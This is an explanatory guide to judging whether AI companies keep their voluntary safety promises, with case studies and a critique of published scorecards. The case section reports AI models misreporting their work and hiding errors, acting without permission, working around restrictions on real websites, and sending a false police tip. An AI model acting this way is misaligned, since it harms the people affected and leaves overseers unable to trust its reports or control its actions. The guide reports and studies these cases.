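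"Weakened before it was tested" needs its own status because the company neither kept such a promise nor broke it. Suppose a company makes ten promises, keeps the six that are easy to keep, and withdraws the other four shortly before they would have applied. If "kept" and "broken" were the only choices, its record would show six kept and none broken, which looks perfect. But calling the other four broken would be unfair, since the company never did what it had said it wouldn't do. Still, others may already have relied on those promises, such as an employee who joined because of them or a government that held off on regulation.

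### Six cases

The register below shows six cases as they stood in early December 2026. The last has two rows because it involves two companies.

| Company | Promise | Made | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for alignment research | July 2023 | July 2027 | Cannot be determined, but the evidence points towards broken |
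| Google | Reports on "all new significant model public releases" | July 2023 | Release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Late |
| xAI | A safety framework "focused on severe risks" | May 2024 | February 2025 | Late |
| Anthropic | "Not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | September 2023 | Whenever safeguards fall short | Weakened before it was tested |
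| OpenAI | To release only models that meet its internal safety standards (no full public wording) | Unclear | Planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, October 2026 | Kept, by OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI | To report misaligned behaviour by its models | September 2026 | Ongoing | Kept so far |
| Anthropic | To share information about risks with companies and governments | July 2023 | No deadline | Kept, but with no deadline for judging a two-month delay |

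#### OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised this work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both its leaders left. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that six people familiar with the team's work said it never received anything close to 20%. Executives also routinely rejected its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for work that made money.

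OpenAI seems to have broken this promise, but its wording makes that hard to prove. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to keep the promise. The company also wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", so alignment research elsewhere in OpenAI might count toward the 20%.

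The phrase "secured to date" also fixed the amount at the level of July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power has grown tenfold since then, a fifth of the old amount is only 2% of the new total, so OpenAI could still meet the literal promise fairly easily, perhaps without trying to.

There is strong evidence that OpenAI gave the team less computing power than most readers would have expected. To settle the remaining questions, OpenAI would have to publish how much computing power it had in July 2023 and how much it has used for alignment research since.

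#### Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users a few days later, but did not publish a system card until mid-April. In TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Google called the release "experimental" and said it had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

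That happened on 17 June, so by Google's reasoning the card was two months early. But the White House commitment covers "public releases", and anyone with a Google account could use the model by the end of March, so the card was about three weeks late. If a company could postpone a card by labelling a model "experimental", it could delay the card indefinitely. An assessor should therefore count from the day the public gets access.

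The card's contents need a separate entry. TechCrunch's *Google's latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say* (2025) quotes experts who found that the first version had too little detail to show whether Google was keeping its safety promises.

#### xAI's safety framework

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. xAI published a draft that day, which applied only to future models, and promised a revised version within three months. It published the final version on 20 August, more than three months after its own deadline, and does not seem to have publicly explained the delay.

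"Late" is the fairer status for xAI because its draft covered none of its existing models and so gave the company no rules to follow, though one could argue that the draft met the Seoul deadline. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, broke their promises. They had published no framework at all when SaferAI, a research organisation, wrote *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

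xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025, between the two versions. SaferAI's researchers report that the draft set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, that Grok 4 exceeded them in tests of cyber skills, and that the final version left them out. xAI didn't break a rule that was in force, because the thresholds existed only in a draft. But "weakened before it was tested" would be too kind, since a model had already passed the thresholds when xAI dropped them. The assessor should record the order of events.

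#### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of the safety frameworks, in September 2023. The policy committed the company to stop training or deploying a model if it could not make the model safe enough. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3, which removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop while competitors carried on. Anthropic published its reasoning at length, and in the new version it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models.

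No public evidence shows that Anthropic had reached the point where the old policy would have required a pause, so the promise was weakened before it was tested. The promise was also less absolute than it sounded. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a clause in the previous version that said Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor lacked equivalent ones. If it did, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. An assessor who had listed the exceptions in the earlier version would have found the February change less surprising.

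#### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the model. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

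In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zeff called OpenAI's decision to scrap it a rare case of a major developer dropping a new release over safety.

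This is better evidence than a statement of good intentions because OpenAI gave up a product it had nearly finished. The model was more capable than its predecessors at completing long tasks alone, so the company probably lost sales by holding it back. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold it back. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its work, and another incident after a summer of them would have hurt the company.

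OpenAI says it kept to its standard, but outsiders can't see exactly what the standard required or how far the model fell short. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An assessor should look for scores for both it and the shelved model on the same two measures, to see whether OpenAI improved the model or lowered its standard. Jain also said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe inside the company as well as for users, so the assessor should ask whether staff still use GPT-6.1 Astra.

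#### Reporting incidents

In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed six new incidents under it. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reported that OpenAI's systems had hidden errors. OpenAI has kept its promise to report incidents so far, but a few months of reports can't show whether it will also disclose incidents that are more embarrassing or more useful to someone suing the company.

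On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that, during tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

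In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the website marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Anthropic's promise to share information about risks had no deadline, so the register can't list the report as late. It can still record four dates: when the incident happened, when the company noticed it, when it told those affected, and when it told the public. A long gap between the incident and the company noticing it suggests poor monitoring, while a long gap between noticing it and telling those affected suggests reluctance to admit the problem. The two-month figure combines these gaps, so it doesn't show which accounts for the delay.

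Both companies found their own incidents and chose how to describe them. A company that looks harder will find more incidents, so a rising number of reports could mean better monitoring, worse behaviour or both. Outsiders can also read METR's investigation of one incident, the attack on Hugging Face.

### What twelve safety frameworks promise

SaferAI's assessment, first published in December 2025, is useful for a register because it records what each company's framework commits it to do. The researchers scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four equally weighted areas:

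- identifying risks;
- analysing them and deciding how much risk is acceptable;
- reducing them;
- governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them.

A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". At least one researcher scored each criterion first, and two others reviewed the results for consistency.

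Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The scores are low partly because the researchers took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risks for decades. But a company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could have scored much higher without new science.

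Scores for transparency about test results ranged from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it promised summaries to the public and its staff, and more information to its board and government bodies. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%. Google DeepMind scored 43% because it "aimed" to inform governments about some dangerous models but did not commit to publishing its results.

These percentages measure only promises to disclose. xAI scored 75% on a related criterion, telling the public about risks, although it had released Grok 4 without a model card. A company that publishes detailed results without having promised to could score close to zero. The researchers acknowledge both problems and say that, without independent audits, outsiders can't tell which companies do more than they promise and which do less.

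All twelve companies scored 0% on whether they promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. OpenAI's later agreement with Apollo Research bars the company from asking Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Assessors should therefore look at companies' contracts with evaluators as well as their frameworks.

SaferAI disclosed that it helped write G42's framework, which came third with a score of 24%. Anthropic's score of 34% is for the May 2025 version of its policy, so it does not reflect the removal of the pause commitment.

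### What companies said when asked

An assessor can also ask a company whether it has kept its promises. On 18 December 2024, for example, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote to companies that had signed the White House commitments, a separate accord on AI in elections, or both. It asked what specific actions they had taken, gave them until 16 January to reply, and suggested that they respond to each numbered commitment in turn.

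Google replied on 17 January and followed the numbering. Some of its answers were easy to check, such as the $10 million fund for safety research that it had set up with other companies and philanthropists. Its claim of "ongoing red teaming" of its most advanced models was harder to check, because it gave no results in that answer. Under information sharing, it cited another promise, its signing of the Seoul commitments, as evidence that it had kept this one.

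Ellen Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon on 28 January, twelve days after the deadline. Her answer did not follow the numbering. It began with Amazon's eight "dimensions" of responsible AI and its encryption of customers' data, then mentioned that Amazon belongs to the Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI. Its most useful claim was that Amazon's Nova image and video models add invisible watermarks to everything they make. Outsiders could test this claim if they could detect the watermarks.

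Two companies that had signed only the elections accord sent shorter replies. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, replied the same day and referred to an update it had already published. Arm, a chip designer, sent a paragraph about its work on labelling the origin of digital content. Neither reply is evidence of bad faith, especially since Arm's role in AI-made election content is indirect.

Narrower questions can produce better answers. In July 2024, a reporter working on Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* asked Meta whether it tested its models for the ability to copy themselves, which the commitments specifically mention. Meta said it did not specifically test for this but did assess whether models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be an early sign of the same ability. This reply was more informative than Amazon's letter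 because Meta admitted a gap and gave a reason to think it was small.

The same article found that companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often with weak measures. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta rewarded people for reporting flaws, but not for reporting ways to trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. The commitment was so vague that these programmes arguably complied with it. A register should therefore record how much the company did, because "kept" can describe both a serious effort and the bare minimum.

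#### Did the promises outlast Biden?

The companies intended the White House commitments to last until regulations covered much the same issues, so the commitments still applied after Joe Biden left office in January 2025. But the new administration had little reason to ask about them, so a company could quietly stop following them.

In March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed that Anthropic had removed a reference to the commitments from its website. Anthropic told TechCrunch that it still stood by them and would add a section showing where its work matched them. Without that statement, an assessor could have wrongly recorded the commitments as withdrawn, so a company that removes a promise from its website should say whether it still applies.

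OpenAI has since promised, in a statement on AI policy, to work with other leading developers on safety standards "with or without government support". The promise has no date and doesn't specify what the standards will cover. For now, an assessor can only record the promise, note which other developers join, and check whether they publish a standard.

### Has the company learned or retreated?

When a company weakens a promise, its supporters may say it has learned from experience, while critics say it has given in to competition. Both explanations are plausible.

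Companies wrote their first frameworks before anyone had much experience of managing risks from advanced AI, so some of the early rules were probably wrong. Rigid rules can also distort judgement. If crossing a threshold forces a company to stop work, its staff have a reason to conclude that a model has not quite crossed it. A more flexible rule might produce a more honest assessment.

Some companies' safety frameworks also take competitors' behavior into account. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had added a line to its framework in April 2025 saying that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's third framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it. If several companies have such clauses, each can use another's lower standards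 to justify lowering its own. The Frontier Model Forum argues, however, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage when competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

Timing can help separate the two explanations. A change looks more like learning if it follows a study or an accident and no launch is approaching, and more like retreat if it comes just before a model would have triggered the old rule. xAI's removal of its thresholds looks more like retreat, because Grok 4 had already exceeded them.

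The new wording is often more informative than the date. Google DeepMind's second framework gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of AI dangerously speeding up AI research. The third refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". If DeepMind had learned that doubling was the wrong threshold, it would probably have chosen another number. The company also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and it is hard to see what lesson would require that. It may have reorganised the councils, but it could then have named their successors.

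xAI made a similar change. In its draft, it committed to having outside experts test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some emergencies. In the final version, it "may" give outside experts fuller versions of its publications and "may" notify law enforcement. Experience might teach a company to test differently or to call a different agency, but it is less likely to teach it to keep every option open.

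A company that is learning should also tighten some rules. In 2026, OpenAI declared its original December 2023 framework obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously and introduced stricter controls. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company had not said when it would resume its largest reinforcement learning run. Competition does not easily explain rules that delay a company's own work. OpenAI was under heavy public pressure after the attack on Hugging Face, but a company can learn by responding to an accident.

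A published explanation is weaker evidence, because a company that is weakening its promises can also write a persuasive one. It is mainly useful for giving outsiders something to check. SaferAI's researchers recommend that companies log each change and the reason for it, and cite Anthropic's February 2026 revision as an example of a more open approach.

For Anthropic, the two explanations overlap. Kaplan argued that a pause by Anthropic alone would not work because competitors would carry on, so the lesson the company said it had learned was about competition. That may be correct, but Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and the promise was valuable mainly because it would have applied when it was hard to keep. The revision is best described as a retreat that the company explained openly.

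Anthropic has argued that it won't stop alone because others would continue. A company that believes this should want rules that make everyone stop together. An assessor can gauge how seriously Anthropic took its argument by recording whether it later supports specific bills of this kind, lobbies against them or stays silent. The same check applies to OpenAI, which has promised to argue for a common international approach to slowing or pausing AI development, even if models then improve less quickly.

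## Using published scorecards and knowing their limits

People who don't have time to check each of a company's promises can use a scorecard, in which researchers ask the same questions about several companies. Scorecards make companies easy to compare, but their percentages look more exact than the judgements behind them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that signed those commitments. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition of an index that began in 2023, scored 13 developers on what they disclose about their main models.

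### How researchers make a scorecard

Making a scorecard usually takes five steps:

1. Write the indicators.
2. Decide what evidence counts and when to stop collecting it.
3. Have two people score each company separately, then settle their disagreements.
4. Let the companies reply.
5. Combine the points into a total.

The two teams made different choices at several of these steps.

| | White House scorecard | 2025 Transparency Index |
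|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 30, all yes or no | 100, all yes or no |
| Evidence | Companies' public documents up to 31 December 2024 | Reports written by seven companies; public documents for the other six |
| If scorers find nothing | No point | No point |
| Agreement before discussion | 75.6% | 89.4% |
| Company replies | None described | A week for a first response, then further discussion |
| Total | Share of indicators met | Number of indicators met |

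A zero doesn't prove that a company did nothing, and researchers often miss documents that would have earned it a point. Wan and colleagues searched for evidence on six companies both by hand and with an AI agent. For each company, the agent found relevant information people had missed on 8 to 17 of the 100 indicators. It also missed information people had found and returned some irrelevant material, so the team checked everything it produced.

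Companies' replies can also change their scores. After Wan and colleagues sent out their first scores, companies clarified or corrected an average of about 19 answers each, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. Some of the zeros in the White House scorecard might have disappeared if companies had been given the same chance to point to a document.

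How a scorecard weights its indicators can change how companies rank. Wang and colleagues weighted all 30 indicators equally. Seven cover public reports and two cover rewards for people who find flaws, so public reports count for more than three times as much. If each of the eight commitments counted equally instead, the average score would fall from 53% to 49% and Microsoft would overtake Google for third place.

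### Taking the White House scorecard apart

OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple came last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for everyone else. Membership earned each of them two scorecard points for sharing information, which explains only a small part of the gap of about ten points between the groups.

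Companies received some points for safeguards that did not apply to them. Eight companies received all four points for marking AI-made images and audio because their main models did not make any. Amazon received one of those four points because its Nova models did not produce audio. Palantir received all three points for protecting model weights because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. These make up 36 of the 256 points awarded.

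Wang and colleagues disclose that they gave these points by default, but someone who reads only the totals won't notice. Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI all scored 37%, or 11 points out of 30. Four of Inflection's points were default points for marking media it did not make. It met seven of the other 26 indicators, or 27%. Excluding each company's inapplicable indicators would lower the overall average to about 49%.

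All 16 companies also received a point for belonging to the same consortium, run by the US AI Safety Institute. Every company passed the indicator on describing what its models can do, which also serves as advertising, and none passed the one on helping citizens understand AI. These three indicators therefore don't distinguish one company from another.

The paper also gives two average scores for protecting model weights, 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results section. The difference comes from Palantir's three default points, without which the average is 16.7%. The paper's text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero on this commitment, but one of its tables gives Palantir 100%. Either way, most companies had published nothing about how they protected their weights.

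#### Credit for vague promises

The commitments on privacy and child protection are so broad that the researchers had to decide what counted as meeting them. They gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did something that worked against the commitment. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

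A company's efforts counted toward the "advance privacy" indicator only if they concerned either a language model's responses to prompts or the company's storage of user data. Ten companies passed: Amazon, Apple, Cohere, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Palantir and Salesforce. Adobe, Anthropic, Inflection, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI did not.

The evidence behind these points varied greatly. Apple had built Private Cloud Compute, its sealed server system. Meta had published a privacy guide for generative AI and expanded its privacy teams. Palantir had a privacy engineering team and had written about its approach. OpenAI had described how it aimed to reduce personal information in training data and its models' answers.

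Anthropic failed this indicator because the researchers found no relevant evidence. Yet at the time the company trained on consumers' chats only if they had agreed, while Meta, according to the Stanford study of privacy policies, offered no clear way to refuse in May 2025. The indicator would have misled anyone who used it to decide where to type something private.

A company can also lose a point because of the terms it uses. To pass the indicator on empowering trust and safety teams, a company had to mention such a team explicitly. OpenAI had set up a Safety and Security Committee, but the company received no points on this indicator because the researchers found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team.

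The reasons for each score are more useful than the totals. Wang and colleagues published a justification for all 480 decisions, and some of these correct the companies' claims. Meta said that publishing its models' capabilities and limits met the commitment to share information. The scorers counted that as public reporting and gave Meta credit for sharing information only because it belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding security flaws but had not specified that they covered its AI systems.

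#### How far the scorers agreed

Two researchers separately scored every indicator for every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, or 75.6%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because two people giving out points at random would agree about half the time. If each gave a point 53% of the time, both would say yes in about 28% of cases (0.53 × 0.53) and both would say no in about 22% (0.47 × 0.47).

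Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. It is 0 when scorers agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.756 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

This figure is a rough estimate that does not appear in the paper. It assumes both scorers gave points at the final average rate. A similar estimate for the Transparency Index is considerably better, between 0.75 and 0.78.

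Wang and colleagues initially disagreed on about seven of the 30 indicators per company. They settled these disagreements by discussion and refined their criteria as the disagreements came up. This probably made the final scores more consistent, but it also means that they set some of the criteria after seeing the evidence. OpenAI met 25 indicators and Anthropic met 24, a difference too small to treat as meaningful given how often the scorers disagreed. The gap between OpenAI and Apple, which met four, is far too large for those disagreements to explain.

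Agreement between scorers doesn't show that an indicator is valid, meaning that it measures the right thing. Two scorers can agree that a company belongs to a consortium even if the company shares nothing there.

The total also doesn't measure the share of promises a company kept, because only the commitment on public reports required companies to publish anything. A company could have honoured the other seven in private and scored zero on them. Wang and colleagues used only companies' own documents and left out leaks, press reports and outside tests. They thought this was fairer because companies could control their own scores, but it also lets a company raise its score by writing more about itself.

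### Taking the Transparency Index apart

The average score in the first edition was 37 out of 100. It rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in 2025, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14.

A fall of 17 points in a year looks like a collapse in openness, but much of it comes from changes to the index itself:

- **New indicators.** *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition. For 2025, Wan and colleagues kept only nine unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and adapted the other 36. Many became stricter. A company used to get a point for almost any description of what its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.
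- **New companies.** Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index and averaged about 22 points. The nine companies scored in both years averaged 49, down from about 55. For them, the fall was about 6 points instead of 17.
- **Fewer reports from companies.** All nine wrote their own reports in 2024. In 2025, the researchers had to write the first versions for Anthropic and Mistral.

This last change matters because companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, compared with 25 for the rest. Companies know things that outsiders can't find, and some published them for the first time in their reports. But less open companies may also be less willing to write a report. On six indicators based on things anyone can look up, such as terms of use or downloadable weights, companies that wrote reports still averaged 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the rest.

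The average also hides large movements in both directions. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose by 16. Mistral fell from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35. (The paper also gives Meta 28 in one place, and gives Anthropic both 43 and 46. Only the higher figures fit the published average.)

#### What companies stopped disclosing

Information that a company used to give and then withheld is better evidence of a retreat than a change in its total score. Wan and colleagues found several examples:

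- OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024, but named nobody in 2025.
- AI21 Labs had disclosed the size of its training data, 1.2 trillion tokens, as well as the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training. For its newer model, it disclosed none of these.
- Meta had given both the type and the number of chips it used. In 2025 it gave the type and the total hours of use, but not the number. It also published no technical report for Llama 4.
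- OpenAI had described in some detail how it detected misuse and warned or banned users. The system card for its o3 model contained much less about this.

The older information was about older models, so the companies had not necessarily removed it, but they no longer disclosed the same information about newer ones.

Mistral's case is less clear. It lost a point for open weights because the researchers scored an open model in 2024 and a closed one, Medium 3, in 2025. The index covers only one main model per company, so a developer can lose the point even if it still releases other models openly.

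#### User data

Companies scored an average of only 25% on the five indicators about how people use their models. No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its main model. Anthropic did comparatively well, partly because it had published findings from one million consumer conversations.

Wan and colleagues also found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI and others did not specify whether or how the company would remove a user's data from its training data on request. OpenAI passed the indicator on keeping and deleting data. Anthropic failed it because its policy did not make clear how a deletion request would affect the training data for current and future models.

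These indicators measure disclosure, so passing them doesn't mean a company protects its users. A company that openly trains on every chat can get the point for naming its sources of user data, while one that collects much less but explains it badly can fail to get it.

The researchers also gave points to companies that said they lacked certain information and named who had it. This rule probably explains why Writer scored 100% on usage data even though no company gave detailed usage figures. Writer and IBM sell mainly to other businesses, and both said they knew little about how those businesses used their models. It is reasonable not to penalise a company for lacking information, but the public learns no more about usage from such an answer.

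#### Open-weight developers

The five developers with open-weight main models averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the eight others. But within the open group, IBM scored 95 and AI21 Labs 66, while DeepSeek scored 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26.

The result reverses if we compare medians, or middle scores, which are 32 for the open group and 37 for the closed one. With so few companies, two high scores are enough to make open developers as a group look more transparent. Someone who wants to know what went into DeepSeek's model should look at DeepSeek's own answers rather than the group average.

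The 2025 edition of the index came out on 9 December 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Wan and colleagues republished it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December, so the index does not cover models released in 2026.

### Why the two scorecards disagree

Six companies appear in both scorecards.

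| | White House scorecard | 2025 Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% (1st of 16) | 35 (7th of 13) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 46 |
| Google | 77% | 41 |
| Amazon | 67% | 39 |
| Meta | 67% | 31 |
| IBM | 53% | 95 (1st of 13) |

Both teams scored OpenAI correctly, but they measured different things. Many of the White House indicators cover testing models for dangers, sharing warnings and rewarding people who find flaws, and OpenAI had published evidence of most of these. The Transparency Index has 34 indicators on what goes into a model, including data, labour, computing power and cost, and OpenAI met no more than three of them.

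The scorecards' results are closer on the subjects they both cover. OpenAI scored 60% on risks and 80% on safety measures in the Transparency Index, well above the averages of 32% and 37%. Together, the two sets of results suggest that OpenAI said a good deal about how it tested its models but very little about how it made them, and a reader who saw only one scorecard would miss half of this.

IBM published no evidence of several things the White House asked for, such as rewards for finding flaws in its AI systems, but it answered almost everything in the Transparency Index, including questions about cost. It estimated that a model in its Granite 3 series with 8 billion parameters cost $10 million. A company selling a fairly small model to businesses may risk little by disclosing this, and may benefit a good deal if customers want to know what they are buying. OpenAI or Google might give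 rivals more useful information by answering the same questions, but that wouldn't explain why they withheld so many other details.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses experts' grades instead of adding up yes-or-no answers. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six areas. The grades range from A+ (4.3) to F (0).

In the 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed overall. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, according to the Future of Life Institute.

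The grades for individual areas are more informative than the overall grades. In information sharing, the best grade was B+ and no company failed. In existential safety, which concerns AI that could threaten humanity's survival, the best grade was D+ and six of the nine companies failed. Someone interested only in openness would therefore underrate the companies by relying on the overall grades.

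Experts can consider things a yes-or-no question misses, such as a company weakening an earlier promise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. But it's harder for an outsider to reproduce a grade than to check whether a document exists. eWeek points out that the grades also don't certify how safely any particular model behaves.

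### Who is keeping score?

The people who make scorecards often have ties to the companies they score, partly because scorecards and companies need people with the same expertise. Wan and colleagues disclose their ties in unusual detail. Kevin Klyman, who worked on both the White House scorecard and the Transparency Index, joined Google in October 2025. The team says it had finalised the scores by then, that he did no further work on the project, and that a colleague reviewed his contributions. Percy Liang co-founded the AI company Together AI and was a consultant to Microsoft until 2023. Both the Stanford centre that houses the index and the centre's parent institute have partnerships with companies, including Google and IBM.

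IBM's first place could therefore look suspicious. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the reports for all 13 companies, so anyone can check the answers, which is the best protection against favouritism. The published results show no sign of it, and Google did not score highly despite its partnership. A scorecard that kept its evidence private would deserve much less trust.

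Rishi Bommasani, who leads the Transparency Index, also helped write the White House scorecard and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The Transparency Index compares companies that signed that code with those that didn't, so readers should know about his work on it, though it is not a financial conflict. He and Klyman worked on both scorecards, and the White House team modelled its method on the index, so agreement between the two scorecards is not fully independent confirmation.

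#### Writing to the test

Companies can learn what earns points. In 2025, for the first time, Wan and colleagues gave companies an example of a good answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the examples.

That isn't necessarily a problem for an index of disclosure. If IBM's answers are accurate, the public learned things that no other developer would reveal. But the index awards points for answers without auditing whether they are true, so an invented answer would earn the same points as an honest one in the same format.

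Companies tailoring what they publish to a scorecard's criteria is a bigger problem when the scorecard uses documents as a proxy for action. In the White House scorecard, a company could earn a point by publishing a page about its programme for detecting insider threats without improving the programme.

Large developers may also aim for a respectable score instead of a high one. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the Transparency Index all finished between fourth and ninth. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing result but see little benefit in standing out.

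A company can also decline to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team contacted in 2024 agreed to write reports, but only 30% did in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and the index doesn't score them. Anthropic and xAI didn't write reports either, but the team scored them anyway because it considered them too important to leave out. Readers therefore can't judge a company's openness from its absence from the ranking.

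#### Do scorecards change what companies do?

The best evidence that scorecards lead companies to disclose more comes from the Transparency Index's second edition. In 2024 the team asked companies to write reports, and those companies published new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. AI21 Labs, Writer and the German developer Aleph Alpha earned about half their points from information they had not published before. Part of the rise in scores came from the new method, but the public still got information that the companies probably would not have gathered in this form if nobody had asked.

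There is also some evidence from model security. Most companies in the White House scorecard had published nothing about how they protected their weights by the end of 2024. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index had described measures against theft. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to new disclosures that companies made for the index. But the two scorecards cover different companies and use slightly different questions, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

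When a company explains why it won't disclose something, assessors can examine its reasons, so even a refusal can be more informative than a blank answer. Google declined to give figures for the computing power it used, explaining that they could help competitors work out its methods and might help attackers. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary.

However, the effect may not last. Fewer companies took part in 2025, and some stopped disclosing things they had disclosed a year earlier. The evidence also comes mainly from the index's own team, which hopes its work makes a difference. A proper test would compare scored companies with similar unscored ones, but there are too few leading developers to do that well.

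Scorecards can also work indirectly, by giving other people information they can use. Wang and colleagues cite a study of an older index, which has rated technology companies on human rights since 2015. The study drew on internal documents and interviews with 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information.

### Questions to ask of any scorecard

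1. What does a company have to do to earn a point? It might have to act, publish a document, join a group or simply not make the product in question.
2. Does a zero mean that the company failed, or could it mean that nobody found any evidence?
3. Who supplied the evidence, and did anyone check that it was true?
4. How often did the scorers agree before they discussed their answers? If they often disagreed, treat companies with similar scores as tied.
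5. Did every company have the same chance to write a report and correct mistakes?
6. Would the order change if each topic counted equally, or if the total left out questions that didn't apply?
7. Are the questions, companies and models the same as in the previous edition? If not, compare only the parts that stayed the same.
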